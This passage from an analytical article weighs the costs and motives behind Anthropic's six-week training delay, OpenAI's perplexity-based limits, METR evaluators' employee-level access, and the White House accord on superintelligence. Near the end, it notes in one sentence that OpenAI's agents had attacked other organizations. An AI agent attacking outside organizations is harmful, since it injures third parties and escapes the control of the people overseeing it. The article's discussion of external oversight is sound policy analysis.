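However, the six-week delay may set progress back by less than six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller research projects continue in the meantime. If that research shortens the eventual training run by two weeks, the model will be only four weeks late. The 14-day wait may also set progress back by less than its full length, because researchers can use a new model for safety and security work as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use, and some of what they learn may help them build better models.

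METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic lost six weeks of the year completely and worked at double speed for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old speed. The delay gives safety staff some extra time but is far too short to cancel the acceleration.

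Some of the work Anthropic is doing with the time also protects its own property. It is making its model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, harder to steal. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Stolen weights could help a competitor as well as a terrorist or a hostile government, so Anthropic would have good reason to do this work even if it cared only about profit.

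### How rivals and investors reacted

No rival is known to have matched the delay. Constantin reported that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei's essay. Amodei wants the law to slow this kind of progress. Within hours of his essay, OpenAI published its own proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. It complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

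OpenAI's proposal would not solve that problem as it stands. It relies on standards that companies agree among themselves, and it does not specify who would check them or what would happen to a company that broke them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

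OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity scores even though competitors could learn from them. But Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, has admitted that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The scores also come from tests on OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Amodei still welcomed the measure as a step towards a common standard.

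Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, closing at $106.45. Earlier reports that day had put the rise at 5% and 7%. The gain added roughly $190 billion to the value of its existing shares, but it may not show that restraint is good for business, because other news could also have affected the price. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) noted weekend rumors that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumors, and some experts thought they were overblown.

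The cost of a six-week delay would be hard to see in one day's trading. A three-month delay cost the hypothetical $1 trillion firm about $19 billion, so a six-week delay would cost it about $9 billion, less than 1% of its value. The cost could be much higher if a rival used the time to take the lead. But if investors expected Anthropic to stay level with its competitors, the delay gave them little reason to sell.

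Some of Anthropic's critics want far more than a delay. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. A modest delay could answer some of this criticism and make it easier to recruit researchers who care about safety, which would offset part of what Anthropic gave up.

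### Outside evaluators with employee access

Companies' claims about pauses would be easier to believe if outsiders could see their systems. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Anthropic promised evaluators this access in September, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

In negotiating the details, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, Reuters reported in October. Days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

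Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison makes METR's position sound stronger than it is. Bank inspectors work for a government, and a bank cannot choose or remove them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there. METR can tell the public about a danger but cannot order Anthropic to stop training a model.

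Even with these limits, the commitment could hurt Anthropic more than a short delay does, because a delay ends after a few weeks but METR could publish something embarrassing at any time. Anthropic would then have to put up with the criticism or remove the evaluators and explain why. Anthropic accepted that risk, which is reasonable evidence that it would accept government auditors with similar access. OpenAI has made a similar promise, but apart from the review by METR and Redwood, there is less evidence so far that it has acted on it.

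### The White House accord

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee the work. Amodei wrote that the accord also supports steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

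Signing the accord placed very little burden on the companies. Unlike the pauses, it did not require any of them to delay a model, and a company that broke it would mainly risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. That may explain why Meta signed after refusing to sign Europe's Code of Practice. The companies could also cite the accord when critics said they were unregulated. President Trump had already rejected a slowdown, so the White House was not about to support a strict law that the accord could have replaced. The accord's main effect on binding rules would have to come through Congress or the states, if lawmakers decided that the companies' promises were enough.

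### Willingness to be regulated, or a way to avoid it?

By November, the companies had reason to worry about new laws. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority if his party won a majority, which it did. A company that had already slowed down voluntarily could persuade the new Congress that a law was unnecessary, or offer its own practices as a model for a mild one.

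Anthropic's conduct does not fit the first of these possibilities well, because a company trying to head off regulation would hardly need to ask for it. In the same essay that announced the delay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He suggested that a law could let the government's AI testing center decide when a pause was necessary, and wrote that a federal law should mainly be a "floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further.

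Anthropic could still be trying to shape the law. According to Johnson, Amodei discussed two ways of slowing AI. One would limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. The other would block training or deployment until safeguards caught up. He preferred the second because it would encourage companies to develop safer technology. That is a good argument, but the second method would also suit a company that considers itself ahead on safety, while a cap on computing power would restrict Anthropic however good its safeguards were.

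OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Its pauses and the shelved release probably hurt it more than Anthropic's delay has hurt Anthropic so far. In September it called for mandatory national rules, but its November proposal gave governments no specific role. If lawmakers adopted that approach, the limits would depend on the kind of mutual promises that fail in the two-company game. OpenAI may intend the agreement to lead to a law, but it would also work as a substitute for one.

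Many of the pauses may have little to do with regulation. An airline that finds a fault in its aircraft will often ground them before a regulator tells it to, because a crash would cost more than the cancelled flights. OpenAI's agents had attacked other organizations, so continuing to train similar models without repairs would have been reckless. Such pauses show that a company will stop when it sees a danger to itself. A regulator would be most useful when the danger falls mainly on other people and the company wants to continue. None of the voluntary pauses tested that case, because each company decided how much its own pause would cost it.
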